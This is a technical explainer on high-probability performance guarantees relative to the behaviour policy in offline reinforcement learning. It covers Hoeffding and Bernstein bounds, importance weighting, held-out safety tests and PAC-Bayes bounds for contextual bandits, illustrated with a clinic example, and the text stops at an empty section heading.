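# High-probability performance guarantees relative to the behaviour policy in offline reinforcement learning

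## What a guarantee relative to the behaviour policy says

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns how to act from a fixed record of past decisions and their results, without trying any decisions of its own. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the policy that produced the record the behaviour policy; other authors call it the "baseline" or "logging policy". The approach suits fields such as healthcare, robotics and driving, where live experiments are expensive or dangerous.

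A policy learned offline is hard to trust because nobody can test it before deploying it. One natural requirement is that it perform at least as well as the policy that collected the data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) aims to guarantee this for a policy trained only on the dataset. Its theorems show that, with high probability, the new policy performs worse than the old one by at most a stated amount.

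### The setting and the form of the guarantee

A Markov decision process can describe a clinic that sees patients with a chronic illness once a month. At each visit the patient is in some state (stable or in relapse), and the doctor chooses one of two actions (the standard drug or a new one). The clinic records a reward of 1 if the next month passes without a hospital admission, and 0 otherwise. The patient then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The process also includes a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

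A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Its return J(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when π acts in the real environment:

J(π) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a good month a year from now counts about 28% as much as one today, and no policy can have a return above 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Suppose the clinic's doctors gave the standard drug at 90% of visits and the new drug at 10%. That habit is the behaviour policy, π_β, and the visits they recorded are the dataset. An algorithm turns the dataset into a learned policy π̂. A safe policy improvement guarantee, in the form that Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, use, is then

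J(π̂) ≥ J(π_β) − ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The probability refers to the random draw of the dataset. If the clinic reran its history many times, with fresh patients and the same prescribing habits, and trained a new policy each time, the inequality would fail in at most a fraction δ of the reruns. Because the return is an average, a policy that satisfies the inequality can still serve some patients badly, so δ is not a patient's risk of harm.

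The permitted loss ζ has the units of the return, so ζ = 0.5 permits a loss of half a good month per patient. A negative ζ certifies an improvement. In some papers, ζ is a tolerance that the user sets. In most of the theorems, it is a formula containing quantities computed from the data, so its value is known only after the data have been collected.

Much of learning theory instead compares the learned policy with the best possible policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys guarantees of this kind. A guarantee relative to the behaviour policy is weaker, but it can be obtained even when the dataset contains nothing about what the best policy would do.

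### Three steps to the permitted loss

The derivation begins with the empirical model, the decision process whose rewards and transition probabilities are the averages seen in the dataset. Write Ĵ(π) for the return of π in that model. Anyone with the data can compute it, for any policy whose actions the data contain. Adding and subtracting two such returns gives an exact identity:

J(π̂) − J(π_β) = (J(π̂) − Ĵ(π̂)) + (Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π_β)) + (Ĵ(π_β) − J(π_β))

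Each of the two outer brackets is the sampling error of one policy, the gap between its return in the empirical model and its true return. We can't observe these errors, but we can bound them. Let e(π) be a number that the sampling error of π exceeds only with small probability. Then, with high probability, the two brackets together subtract at most e(π̂) + e(π_β).

What remains is the middle bracket, the gain in the empirical model, which needs no bound because it is computable. Collecting the terms gives

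ζ = e(π̂) + e(π_β) − (Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π_β)).

The permitted loss is the sum of the two sampling errors minus the gain. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee with a ζ of this form for conservative Q-learning, which lowers its value estimates for actions that are rare in the data.

In a simplified version of the clinic's problem, each patient makes one visit and all patients are in the same state, so the return is the success rate. Of 1,000 patients, 900 received the standard drug and 540 of them did well (60%); 100 received the new drug and 70 did well (70%). The candidate policy gives everyone the new drug. In the empirical model its return is 0.70, against 0.61 for the doctors' mixture of the two drugs. Whether this gain of 0.09 is enough depends on the sampling errors.

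### Hoeffding's inequality

The standard tool for bounding them is Hoeffding's inequality. Let n independent observations each lie between 0 and B. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|average − true mean| ≤ B √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With B = 1, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.136. It falls to 0.068 at n = 400 and to 0.014 at n = 10,000, so halving the error takes four times the data. Independent errors partly cancel, so the spread of a sum of n observations grows only as √n, and dividing by n to get the average leaves a spread proportional to 1/√n. Increasing confidence takes much less additional data than increasing precision. At n = 100, cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% widens the bound only from 0.136 to 0.195.

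These theorems assume bounded rewards because their error bounds include the factor B. Suppose that the new drug caused, in one patient in 10,000, an outcome worth −10,000. The true mean would drop by a full point, yet 100 records would contain no such case 99% of the time. No formula based on the number of records alone could account for this, so the theorems exclude it by assumption. In problems with many steps, rewards between 0 and R_max and a discount factor γ below 1 keep the return between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), and this upper limit replaces B. In the clinic example, moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the limit from 10 to 100 and the error bound for an average over 1,000 patient histories from 0.43 to 4.3.

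In the single-visit clinic example, two bounds must both hold. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so allowing each bound a failure rate of 2.5% keeps the total at or below 5%. The new drug's 100 records give e(π̂) = 0.148 and all 1,000 records give e(π_β) = 0.047, so ζ = 0.148 + 0.047 − 0.09 = 0.105. In the data, the new drug does nine percentage points better than the behaviour policy, but the guarantee still allows it to do up to 10.5 points worse. With ten times as many patients and the same success rates, the errors shrink to 0.047 and 0.015 and ζ becomes −0.028, which certifies an improvement.

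This calculation assumes that the candidate was fixed before anyone looked at the data, but an offline learning algorithm picks its policy because the policy looked good in those data. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the example of choosing among several options by their average outcomes, where an option with very few trials can have the highest average by luck even though a better one has plenty of data. As the number of candidates grows, at least one large error becomes nearly certain. If 100 independent estimates each have a 5% chance of exceeding their error bound, the chance that at least one does is 99.4%, and choosing the highest estimate favours those that err upwards.

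The bound must therefore hold for every policy the algorithm might have chosen. For m candidates, the union bound replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2m/δ). If the clinic's patients are sorted into 20 types, with two possible drugs for each, there are about a million deterministic policies. The logarithm then rises from 3.7 to 17.6, and the error bound slightly more than doubles. For problems with finitely many states, Simão and colleagues describe another method, which bounds the error in the reward and transition estimates for each state-action pair. With probability 1 − δ, the true environment then lies in a set of plausible models, which limits the sampling error of every policy.

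### Coverage, importance weights and the chi-squared divergence

The new drug's error bound was three times that of the doctors' mixture because only a tenth of the records concerned it. Coverage is the general name for how well the dataset contains the states and actions that a given policy would visit. The concentrability coefficient puts a number on it:

C(π) = the largest value, over all state-action pairs, of (how often π visits the pair) / (how often the data contain it),

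where both frequencies are shares of the total and visits count with their discount. For the policy that always gives the new drug, C = 1/0.1 = 10. Had the doctors never prescribed it, C would be infinite. For the behaviour policy itself C = 1, as Jiang and Xie note, provided that the data follow its visiting frequencies. Once there is more than one step, the visits of a new policy depend on the unknown transition probabilities, so C usually appears in theorems as an assumption and not as something the user can calculate.

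Whether a theorem needs the data to cover one policy or all policies makes a large difference. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, points out that in Go almost every state-action pair is reachable under some policy, so even uniform data leave a coefficient that grows with the number of states. Jiang and Xie give a more extreme example, a decision tree in which every sequence of actions ends in a different state. With two actions and 20 steps there are 2²⁰ paths, so for any data distribution some policy has a coefficient of at least a million. A bound containing such a number is usually vacuous, because it permits a loss as large as any that could occur. Guarantees relative to the behaviour policy have an advantage here, because their comparator is the one policy that the data cover by construction.

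The importance weight of an action, w(a) = π(a)/π_β(a), is a closely related quantity. It is the action's probability under the evaluated policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. For the policy that always gives the new drug, w is 0 for the standard drug and 10 for the new one. Multiplying each recorded reward by its weight and averaging the results estimates the new policy's return. Here, 70 successes times 10, divided by 1,000 patients, is again 0.70. The weight of a whole trajectory is the product of the weights of its actions, which can become enormous. If a patient received the new drug at twelve visits in a row, their trajectory would have a weight of 10¹².

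The largest weight describes only the worst case. The chi-squared divergence is an average measure of distance from the behaviour policy:

χ²(π, π_β) = the mean of (w − 1)² over actions drawn from π_β.

Expanding the square gives mean(w²) − 2 mean(w) + 1. The mean weight is always 1, because summing π_β(a) · π(a)/π_β(a) over the actions just sums the probabilities of π. Therefore

mean(w²) = 1 + χ²(π, π_β).

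For the policy that always gives the new drug, mean(w²) = 0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 10² = 10, and the divergence is 9. Milder departures from the doctors' habits are far closer:

| Share of patients given the new drug | Largest weight | Mean squared weight | Chi-squared divergence | Equivalent records out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (behaviour policy) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 2 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 900 |
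| 50% | 5 | 2.78 | 1.78 | 360 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 100 |

The last column, 1,000 divided by the mean squared weight, shows why the divergence appears so often in these theorems. In the single-visit clinic, Hoeffding's inequality gives a policy the error bound √((1 + χ²) ln(2/δ) / (2n)), as if the dataset had shrunk by a factor of 1 + χ². Always prescribing the new drug leaves the equivalent of 100 records, the number of patients who took it. Prescribing it to 20% of patients instead of 10% leaves the equivalent of 900.

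### Which behaviour policy?

"The behaviour policy" can mean three different comparators, and a theorem about one does not automatically apply to the others. If software made the past decisions, the policy is known because the code gives the probability of every action. If people made them, as in a clinic, a true policy exists but nobody has written it down. The third comparator is an estimate of that true policy, which an analyst can get by calculating the fraction of visits to each state in which each action was taken, or by training a classifier to imitate the recorded choices (behaviour cloning).

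Kumar and colleagues prove their guarantee relative to the estimated policy, as does *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which calls its comparator the data-implied behaviour policy. This comparator changes with the dataset, and its return may be well below that of the policy that collected the data. Simão and colleagues measured the gap in a simulated helicopter task. The true policy averaged 2.27, while a neural network trained to imitate it averaged 1.47 with 3,000 recorded transitions and 1.88 with 10,000. On the smaller dataset, a policy could therefore match the imitation exactly, with a ζ of zero, and still fall 0.8 short of the true policy. In randomly generated problems with 50 states, the average gap was small and closed quickly with more data.

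A guarantee relative to the true but unknown policy has to pay for this gap. Simão and colleagues show that a method with permitted loss ζ and failure probability δ, when run with the estimated policy in place of the real one, has a permitted loss of

ζ + (2R_max/(1 − γ)) √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

relative to the true policy, with failure probability δ + 2δ′. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of trajectories, not of single decisions. For the monthly clinic, with two states, two drugs, γ = 0.9, δ′ = 0.01 and 1,000 patient histories, the extra term is about 2.5 on a scale that ends at 10. With 50 states and four actions it is 11.1, and the bound is vacuous. Their proof applies the method's original guarantee to the estimate as though the estimate had generated the data. That is sound when the underlying error bounds hold for all policies at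 once, and less clearly so otherwise, since the estimate comes from the same dataset.

Simão and colleagues explain that no setting of the method can remove the extra term. If one did, we could take an empty dataset, claim that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect the method to return a policy at least as good.

If the behaviour policy π_β is known, by contrast, a perfect guarantee requires no data, because deploying π_β again gives zero loss with certainty, so ζ = 0. (The clinic can do the same without knowing the policy, by letting the doctors carry on.) The three-step template does not recover this result. Applied to π̂ = π_β in the single-visit clinic, it permits a loss of 0.094, because it counts the same sampling error twice. *Behavior Prior Representation learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead uses the error in the estimated improvement over π_β. This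 error is zero when π̂ = π_β, since any policy's improvement over itself is zero both in the model and in reality. In the clinic, this amounts to weighting each record by w − 1 instead of w, which replaces 1 + χ² with χ² in the error bound. For the policy that always gives the new drug, still treated as fixed in advance, ζ drops from 0.105 to 0.039.

The same idea can guide the choice of policy. Jiang and Xie describe a learner that selects the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a reference policy across all models consistent with the data. The reference policy's improvement over itself is zero in every model, so the selected policy's worst-case improvement is at least zero. If the true model is among those consistent with the data, the selected policy is therefore no worse than the reference.

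A small ζ is therefore weak evidence of a good method. Each method has a conservatism constant, which sets how strongly it penalises or forbids departures from the data. Simão and colleagues describe the two extremes for their method. At one extreme, it must copy the behaviour policy, so both the error and the improvement are zero. At the other, it can choose whatever looks best in the empirical model, and nothing limits the error. The same choice arises in the clinic. With 1,000 patients and the sharper bound, every policy that prescribes more of the new drug has a positive ζ, and only the doctors' own mixture reaches zero. With 10,000 patients, raising the new drug's share to 20% gives a certified gain of about 0.005, and prescribing it to everyone gives a certified gain of 0.049.

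## Reweighting whole trajectories: high-confidence policy improvement

The certificates for the single-visit clinic assumed that the candidate policy was fixed before anyone looked at the data. Setting part of the data aside makes that assumption true. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) built a learning algorithm on this idea in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. The algorithm relies on a lower confidence bound they derived in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), where "off-policy" means that the data came from a different policy than the one being evaluated.

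### The held-out safety test

The user chooses a failure probability δ and a minimum acceptable return L. Setting L to J(π_β) permits no loss, and setting it to J(π_β) − ζ permits a loss of ζ. The algorithm then takes four steps:

1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate policy. Among the policies predicted to pass the test, choose the one with the highest estimated return. If there are none, choose the one with the highest predicted lower bound.
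3. From the test set, compute a lower bound that exceeds the candidate's true return with probability at most δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least L. Otherwise report "no solution found" and keep the behaviour policy.

Given the training set, the candidate is a fixed policy, and the test trajectories were not used to choose it. A candidate whose true return is below L can pass only if the bound exceeds that return, which happens with probability at most δ. The test covers only one policy, so it needs no union bound over the policies searched, and the guarantee holds for any search method.

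The guarantee is that the algorithm returns a bad policy with probability at most δ, where runs that return nothing count as successes. The chance that a returned policy is bad can therefore be higher than δ. For example, if the search only finds bad candidates, every policy that passes the test is bad.

### Lower bounds for heavy-tailed weights

Each test trajectory τ gives one estimate of the candidate's return:

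X = R(τ) × ∏ₜ π̂(aₜ|sₜ) / π_β(aₜ|sₜ)

R(τ) is the trajectory's return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the product is its importance weight. On average, X equals the candidate's rescaled return. The environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. The estimate therefore needs no model of the environment and works even if the records show only part of the state, but it needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities. If the candidate takes actions that the behaviour policy never takes, X is too low on average, so a lower bound remains valid.

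Let b be the largest possible value of X. With probability at least 1 − δ, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives

J(π̂) ≥ average of X − b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The difficulty is that b can be very large. Thomas and colleagues collected 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but b, the largest possible value, was over a billion.

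Their remedy is to cap each estimate at a threshold c, replacing X with Y = min(X, c). Capping can only lower the mean, so any lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on J(π̂). And Y lies between 0 and c, however large b is. Applying an existing result, the empirical Bernstein inequality, to the capped values gives

J(π̂) ≥ average of Y − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

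where V is the sample variance of Y. A high cap inflates the last term, while a low cap discards part of the mean. The theorem requires a cap that does not depend on the values it caps, so the authors choose c on a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest. In Mountain Car the best cap was about 100.

| Method | What it uses about the range of X | 95% lower bound in Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
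| Hoeffding | Largest possible value, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Largest possible value, divided by n | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Capped estimates | The cap c | 0.154 |

All four bounds are exact, meaning they hold at any sample size without assuming a shape for the distribution. Anderson's bound also requires that a single policy collected all the data.

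The next experiment evaluated a new advertising policy in a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. The behaviour policy's return was about 0.0765 clicks per 20-step trajectory, and the new policy's was about 0.086. With 2 million trajectories, the capped bound reached 0.077, which certified about a twentieth of the true gain. With 5 million, it reached 0.0803, which certified about 40% of the gain. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22.

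Thomas and colleagues also offer two approximate bounds that need less data. Student's t-test treats the average of X as normally distributed, which is only true in the limit of many trajectories. The bootstrap resamples the recorded dataset 2,000 times with replacement and uses the spread of the resulting averages, corrected for skewness. It assumes the recorded data represent the true distribution well. In a simulation with a skewed distribution, the capped bound never failed in 100,000 trials. The t-test's failure rate started below the permitted 5% and approached it as the sample grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. Thomas and colleagues call their algorithm "safe" with the capped bound and "semi-safe" with either approximation.

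### What the algorithm achieved

In Mountain Car, the algorithm with the capped bound never changed the policy with 50 trajectories. With 900 it produced improvements, and with 5,000 it found an optimal policy, as did the versions with approximate bounds. The bootstrap version needed the least data. When the algorithm ran repeatedly, using certified policies to collect more data, the bootstrap version certified improvements with as few as 50 trajectories.

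Repeating the procedure weakens the guarantee, because the probability of at least one failure over k rounds can be as high as kδ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) gives this bound as a correction to the original figure of 2δ. At δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds. The tested version also reuses test data that have already influenced which policies it runs, so its guarantee is exact only until the first policy change. Measured failure rates were still far below 5%, at zero in a small grid world and the advertising problem and under 0.6% in Mountain Car.

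In all these experiments, L was an empirical estimate of the initial policy's return, so the guarantee is relative to that estimate, and δ does not cover the estimate's error. To get a guarantee relative to the true J(π_β), one could split δ between a lower bound on the candidate's return and an upper bound on the behaviour policy's return, and require the lower bound to exceed the upper bound.

### Exponential growth with the horizon

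Suppose that the behaviour policy chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and the candidate always takes one particular action in each state. Over 20 steps, a recorded trajectory agrees with the candidate throughout with probability 1 in 2²⁰. Its weight is then 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, and every other trajectory has weight 0. For an error of 0.1 at δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n = b² ln(1/δ) / (2 × 0.1²) = 1,048,576² × 2.996 / 0.02 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ trajectories.

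A website with a million visitors a day would need about 450,000 years to collect that many trajectories. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, reduces the number of trajectories needed to about 650 million. Jiang and Xie explain that importance weights lie between 0 and b and average 1, so their mean square is at most b. The required sample therefore grows with b instead of b², though it still doubles with every additional step.

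Jiang and Xie point out how strange this is when the environment has only one state. With 20 steps, 1,000 trajectories would contain about 10,000 records of each action, more than enough to estimate both rewards. Trajectory weighting cannot pool these records, because it makes no assumptions about states and so treats every sequence of actions as a separate case.

The growth is slower for policies close to π_β, but it is still exponential. If the clinic's doctors prescribe the new drug at 10% of visits regardless of the patient's state, a policy that raises the share to 20% has a mean squared weight of 1.11 per visit. Over 12 monthly visits, the mean squared weight is 1.11¹² ≈ 3.5, so 1,000 patient histories are worth about 280. If the histories cover five years, 1,000 are worth about two. For a policy that prescribes the new drug at half of all visits, 1,000 one-year histories are worth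 less than a hundredth of one history. Language models trained on text from an earlier version of the model have the same problem, with every token as a step. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) measures it with the same quantity, the effective sample size.

A common refinement multiplies each reward only by the weights of the actions up to that point. This lowers the variance, but *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that the variance can still grow exponentially. In large state spaces, no method avoids exponential data requirements in general without further assumptions.

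### Regularisation: staying where the weights are small

Thomas and colleagues control the distance from the initial policy, π₀, by searching only over mixtures of the form απ + (1 − α)π₀. The conservatism constant here is α, and smaller values are more cautious. With α = 0.5, an action that π₀ takes 40% of the time must keep a probability between 20% and 70%. The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation within the training set. In Mountain Car, this meant the capped bound needed 400 trajectories instead of 900 to yield an improvement. A bad choice of α can waste data or miss improvements, but it cannot invalidate the guarantee, because the safety test comes afterwards.

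Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, put the caution into the objective itself. Let d₂ be the mean squared weight of a trajectory, which equals one plus the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' trajectory distributions. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the variance of the average of X is at most d₂/n. Cantelli's inequality states that an average with variance σ² exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most σ²/(σ² + t²). Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

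J(π̂) ≥ average of X − λ √(d₂ / n), where λ = √((1 − δ)/δ).

The penalty grows with the distance from the behaviour policy and shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Its strength λ depends only on δ: it is 4.4 at δ = 0.05, 2 at δ = 0.2, and 0 at δ = 1. The bound does not involve the largest possible weight, which can be infinite for policies with continuous actions. But tightening the guarantee from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.001 makes the penalty seven times as large, while Hoeffding's error term grows by only about half.

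The table shows how mixing the candidate with the behaviour policy changes the amount of data needed for an error of 0.1 at δ = 0.05 in the 20-step coin-toss example.

| α | Largest weight | Mean squared weight d₂ | Trajectories needed (Hoeffding) | Trajectories needed (Metelli and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 6,800 | 2,300 |
| 0.5 | 3,325 | 87 | 1.7 billion | 165,000 |
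| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2 billion |

POIS, the algorithm of Metelli and colleagues, searches for the policy with the highest penalised estimate, collects new trajectories with it, and repeats. The theorem does not directly cover this procedure, because the theorem assumes a policy fixed in advance, whereas POIS chooses the policy that maximises the bound on the same data. POIS also replaces d₂ with an estimate, because d₂ depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

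In the experiments, λ also served as a tuning constant rather than a statement of confidence. In Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, δ = 0.2 kept the policy too close to the previous one, while values near 1 let it move too far. The best setting was δ = 0.4, but few people would deploy a policy based on a guarantee with a 40% failure rate. Overall, POIS performed about as well as TRPO and PPO, two widely used online algorithms.

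A more recent method, *Hi-CoLA* (Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2026), maximises the capped bound directly. The paper applies it to buses that can leave their route to pick up passengers on request, and describes earlier methods with explicit guarantees as slow and needing a lot of data. The capped bound takes a lot of computation, and trajectories above the cap contribute no gradient. *Hi-CoLA* therefore trains a neural network to predict the bound from a policy's parameters, then improves the policy by following the network's gradient while staying close to the behaviour policy. Because the network only approximates the bound, a certificate still requires computing the real bound on fresh trajectories.

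### Doubly robust estimates and the model-based bootstrap

Another way to reduce the variance is to let a model do most of the work and use the weights only to correct its errors. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, define an estimate that works backwards from the end of each trajectory:

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ ( rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) )

Here wₜ is the importance weight of the action at step t. Q̂ is the model's estimate of the return from taking action aₜ and then following the candidate, and V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the candidate's actions. If the model is fitted to separate data, the overall estimate of the candidate's return is unbiased even when the model is wrong.

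In the single-visit clinic, the policy that always prescribes the new drug has a true success rate of 70%. The variance per patient is 6.51 for the ordinary weighted estimate and 2.1 for the doubly robust estimate with a perfect model, which cuts the standard error for 1,000 patients from 0.081 to 0.046. The remaining variance comes from the patients' own outcomes, and no model can remove it. Jiang and Li prove a corresponding limit for problems with many steps. If every history counts as a separate state, the variance of any unbiased estimator includes a sum of squared trajectory weights. A good model can therefore reduce the variance considerably but not remove its exponential growth.

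They also tested the estimate for safe policy improvement, in Mountain Car with 100 steps. The learner chose the candidate with the highest lower bound, or kept the behaviour policy if no bound exceeded that policy's value. With doubly robust estimates, it accepted bolder policies and gained much more than with ordinary weighting. In a test with deliberately bad candidates and 5,000 trajectories, the doubly robust method was about as safe as ordinary weighting. But the bounds relied on a normal approximation, because strict intervals are usually too conservative. The learner also chose the best of 40 candidates by their bounds on held-out data, without correcting for the number of comparisons.

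Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, do make that correction. They study language models that generate N responses and return the one with the highest score. Their method picks the N with the largest lower bound on improvement over the original model, and uses N = 1 if no bound is positive. They treat a whole response as one action, so its weight never exceeds N, whatever the response's length. Their no-harm guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

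One method in *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) drops the weights altogether. It resamples the trajectories 2,000 times, fits a model to each new dataset, simulates the candidate policy in each model, and takes the 5th percentile of the resulting returns as the lower bound. In two test problems, this method and a doubly robust bootstrap generally gave lower bounds closer to the true return, with less data, than weighting alone. Their failure rates were near or below 5%, except with extremely small datasets.

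Both methods give up the finite-sample guarantee, and the model-based one can also have a bias that more data does not remove. When Hanna and colleagues used a class of models that could not represent the true dynamics, the bound settled too low. An error in the other direction would have made it unsafe. They derived a limit on this bias, but it scales with the largest possible return and is too loose to subtract in practice. The doubly robust bootstrap avoids this lasting bias, but in small samples it pulls the estimate towards the behaviour policy's return. They consider this harmless when the question is whether the candidate beats that policy.

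*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) derives bounds from single transitions instead of whole trajectories, but the bounds are guaranteed only if the candidate policy's true value function belongs to a class chosen in advance.

For cases that need a strict guarantee, Hanna and colleagues recommend the exact bounds on weighted returns, provided there are enough data. The clinic cannot use these bounds if nobody knows the doctors' prescribing probabilities. Hanna and colleagues note that the model-based bootstrap may then be the only way to get a confidence interval.

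## Certificates for one-step decisions: PAC-Bayes bounds

Trajectory weights become unmanageable because they multiply one ratio per step. A contextual bandit has only one step, in which the learner sees a context x, takes an action a, and receives a reward r between 0 and 1. A website that picks one advertisement for each visitor faces this problem, as does the single-visit clinic if the doctor also knows the patient's type. The return J(π) is the average reward, and each record has one importance weight, π(a|x)/π_β(a|x). If π_β picks uniformly among 10 actions, no weight exceeds 10, whereas a trajectory weight over 20 steps could reach 10²⁰.

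With weights of this size, the learner does not need a held-out test set. It can use all the data to compute a lower bound that holds for every policy simultaneously, then choose the policy with the highest bound. *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin, 2023) does this with PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct").

### The price of leaving the behaviour policy

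A PAC-Bayes bound treats a policy as a mixture of decision rules, where each rule θ assigns one action to each context. The policy π_Q draws a rule at random from a distribution Q and follows it. Sakhi and colleagues prove that every policy has this form. Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes a reference distribution P, called the prior. The learner then chooses Q, which is called the posterior although it need not come from Bayes's rule. The natural prior is one for which π_P is the behaviour policy.

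The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q‖P) = the mean of ln( Q(θ)/P(θ) ) over rules drawn from Q.

The divergence KL(Q‖P) is zero when Q = P. If P is uniform over m rules and Q puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln m, which is also the union bound's penalty for m candidates. A prior centred on the behaviour policy gives a smaller penalty to rules that resemble that policy and a larger one to rules that don't.

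The proof starts from an inequality that holds for any function f of the rule:

mean of f over Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( mean of e^f over P ).

Let Ĵ now stand for the importance-weighted average of the recorded rewards, and let b be the largest possible weighted reward. For a constant λ > 0 chosen in advance, take

f(θ) = λn( Ĵ(θ) − J(θ) ) − λ²nb²/8.

Hoeffding's lemma, the step behind Hoeffding's inequality, shows that e^f averages at most 1 over random datasets. Its mean over P therefore exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Otherwise, dividing by λn gives

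J(π_Q) ≥ Ĵ(π_Q) − ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / (λn) − λb²/8.

The bound can fail only on an event that depends on the prior P and the data but not on the posterior Q. Outside that event, it holds for all posteriors simultaneously, including one that the learner picks because it looks good in the data.

Only two terms depend on Q, so maximising the bound means maximising Ĵ(π_Q) − KL(Q‖P)/(λn). The KL term acts as a regulariser: each unit of divergence must earn at least 1/(λn) in estimated return. Here λ is the conservatism constant, and smaller values are more cautious. Balancing the bound's two error terms makes λ proportional to 1/√n, so the price of a unit of divergence also falls as 1/√n. (KL-regularised objectives have the same shape, but usually leave the coefficient to the user.)

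Suppose the clinic has 20 equally common types of patient, each with the same success rates (70% and 60%) and prescribing habits as before, so b = 10. With λ = 1/√n, the regularised optimum raises the new drug's share to only 15% with 10,000 patients, but to 94% with a million. If J(π_β) is known, the bound at δ = 0.05 certifies a gain of about 0.03 with a million patients, out of a true gain of 0.084. With 10,000 patients it certifies no gain, because the error terms add up to 0.16.

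Earlier bandit methods used penalties of this form but tuned their strength on held-out data. Sakhi and colleagues object that the tuned objective no longer bounds the true return. The tuning also relies on the same high-variance estimates that the penalty was meant to guard against. In their method, the constants come from the theorem, and the user deploys the learned policy only if its lower bound exceeds J(π_β). The average recorded reward estimates J(π_β), and with 57,000 records, Hoeffding's inequality puts the error below 0.006 with 97.5% confidence.

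### Clipping

The bound above scales with b, so one rare action can make it very loose. Weight clipping limits this effect by replacing π_β(a|x) in the denominator with a floor τ wherever π_β(a|x) is below τ. No weight then exceeds 1/τ, but the estimate leaves out part of the reward from rare actions. In the clinic, a floor of 0.2 would halve the new drug's weight from 10 to 5 and its estimated success rate from 0.70 to 0.35. Because rewards are never negative, clipping can only lower the estimate, so a lower bound remains valid, as it did with capped trajectory estimates. Clipping the denominator instead of the whole weight also keeps the estimate linear in the policy, so the estimate for a mixture is the average of the estimates for its rules.

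Sakhi and colleagues compare three bounds for clipped estimates. The oldest, which London and Sandler used in 2019, has an error of order (1/τ)√(KL/n). A bound based on work by Olivier Catoni is never looser than the oldest. The table shows both bounds for an estimated return of 0.8, with 57,000 records, 10 actions, τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| KL divergence from the prior | Lower bound, London and Sandler type | Lower bound, Catoni type |
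|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 500 | −0.66 (vacuous) | 0.49 |

The older bound has a penalty of 0.18 even when the policy has not changed. With the best constant, the Catoni-type error shrinks roughly as √(KL/(τn)). The paper's 1/n rate comes from fixing the constant at a value that also lowers the estimated return by about 1%, however much data there is. The Catoni-type bound therefore improves on the older one mainly by depending less strongly on τ.

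Their third bound is new and takes the variance into account. It subtracts a constant c from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards. With c = 1/2, shifted rewards lie between −1/2 and 1/2, so their squares are at most 1/4. Clipping can now raise the estimate as well as lower it, so the bound subtracts a correction computed from the two policies' action probabilities. Ignoring that correction and logarithmic terms, the error is about (0.7 + √V)√(KL/n), where V is an average of the squared clipped weights. V is at most 1/τ, and equals 1/τ when π_β is uniform and τ is one over the number of actions. For a KL divergence of 500 and 57,000 records, the error is 0.36 if V = 10 and 0.16 if V = 1. The error of the Catoni-type bound in the table is 0.31 in either case.

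### When the bounds certify an improvement

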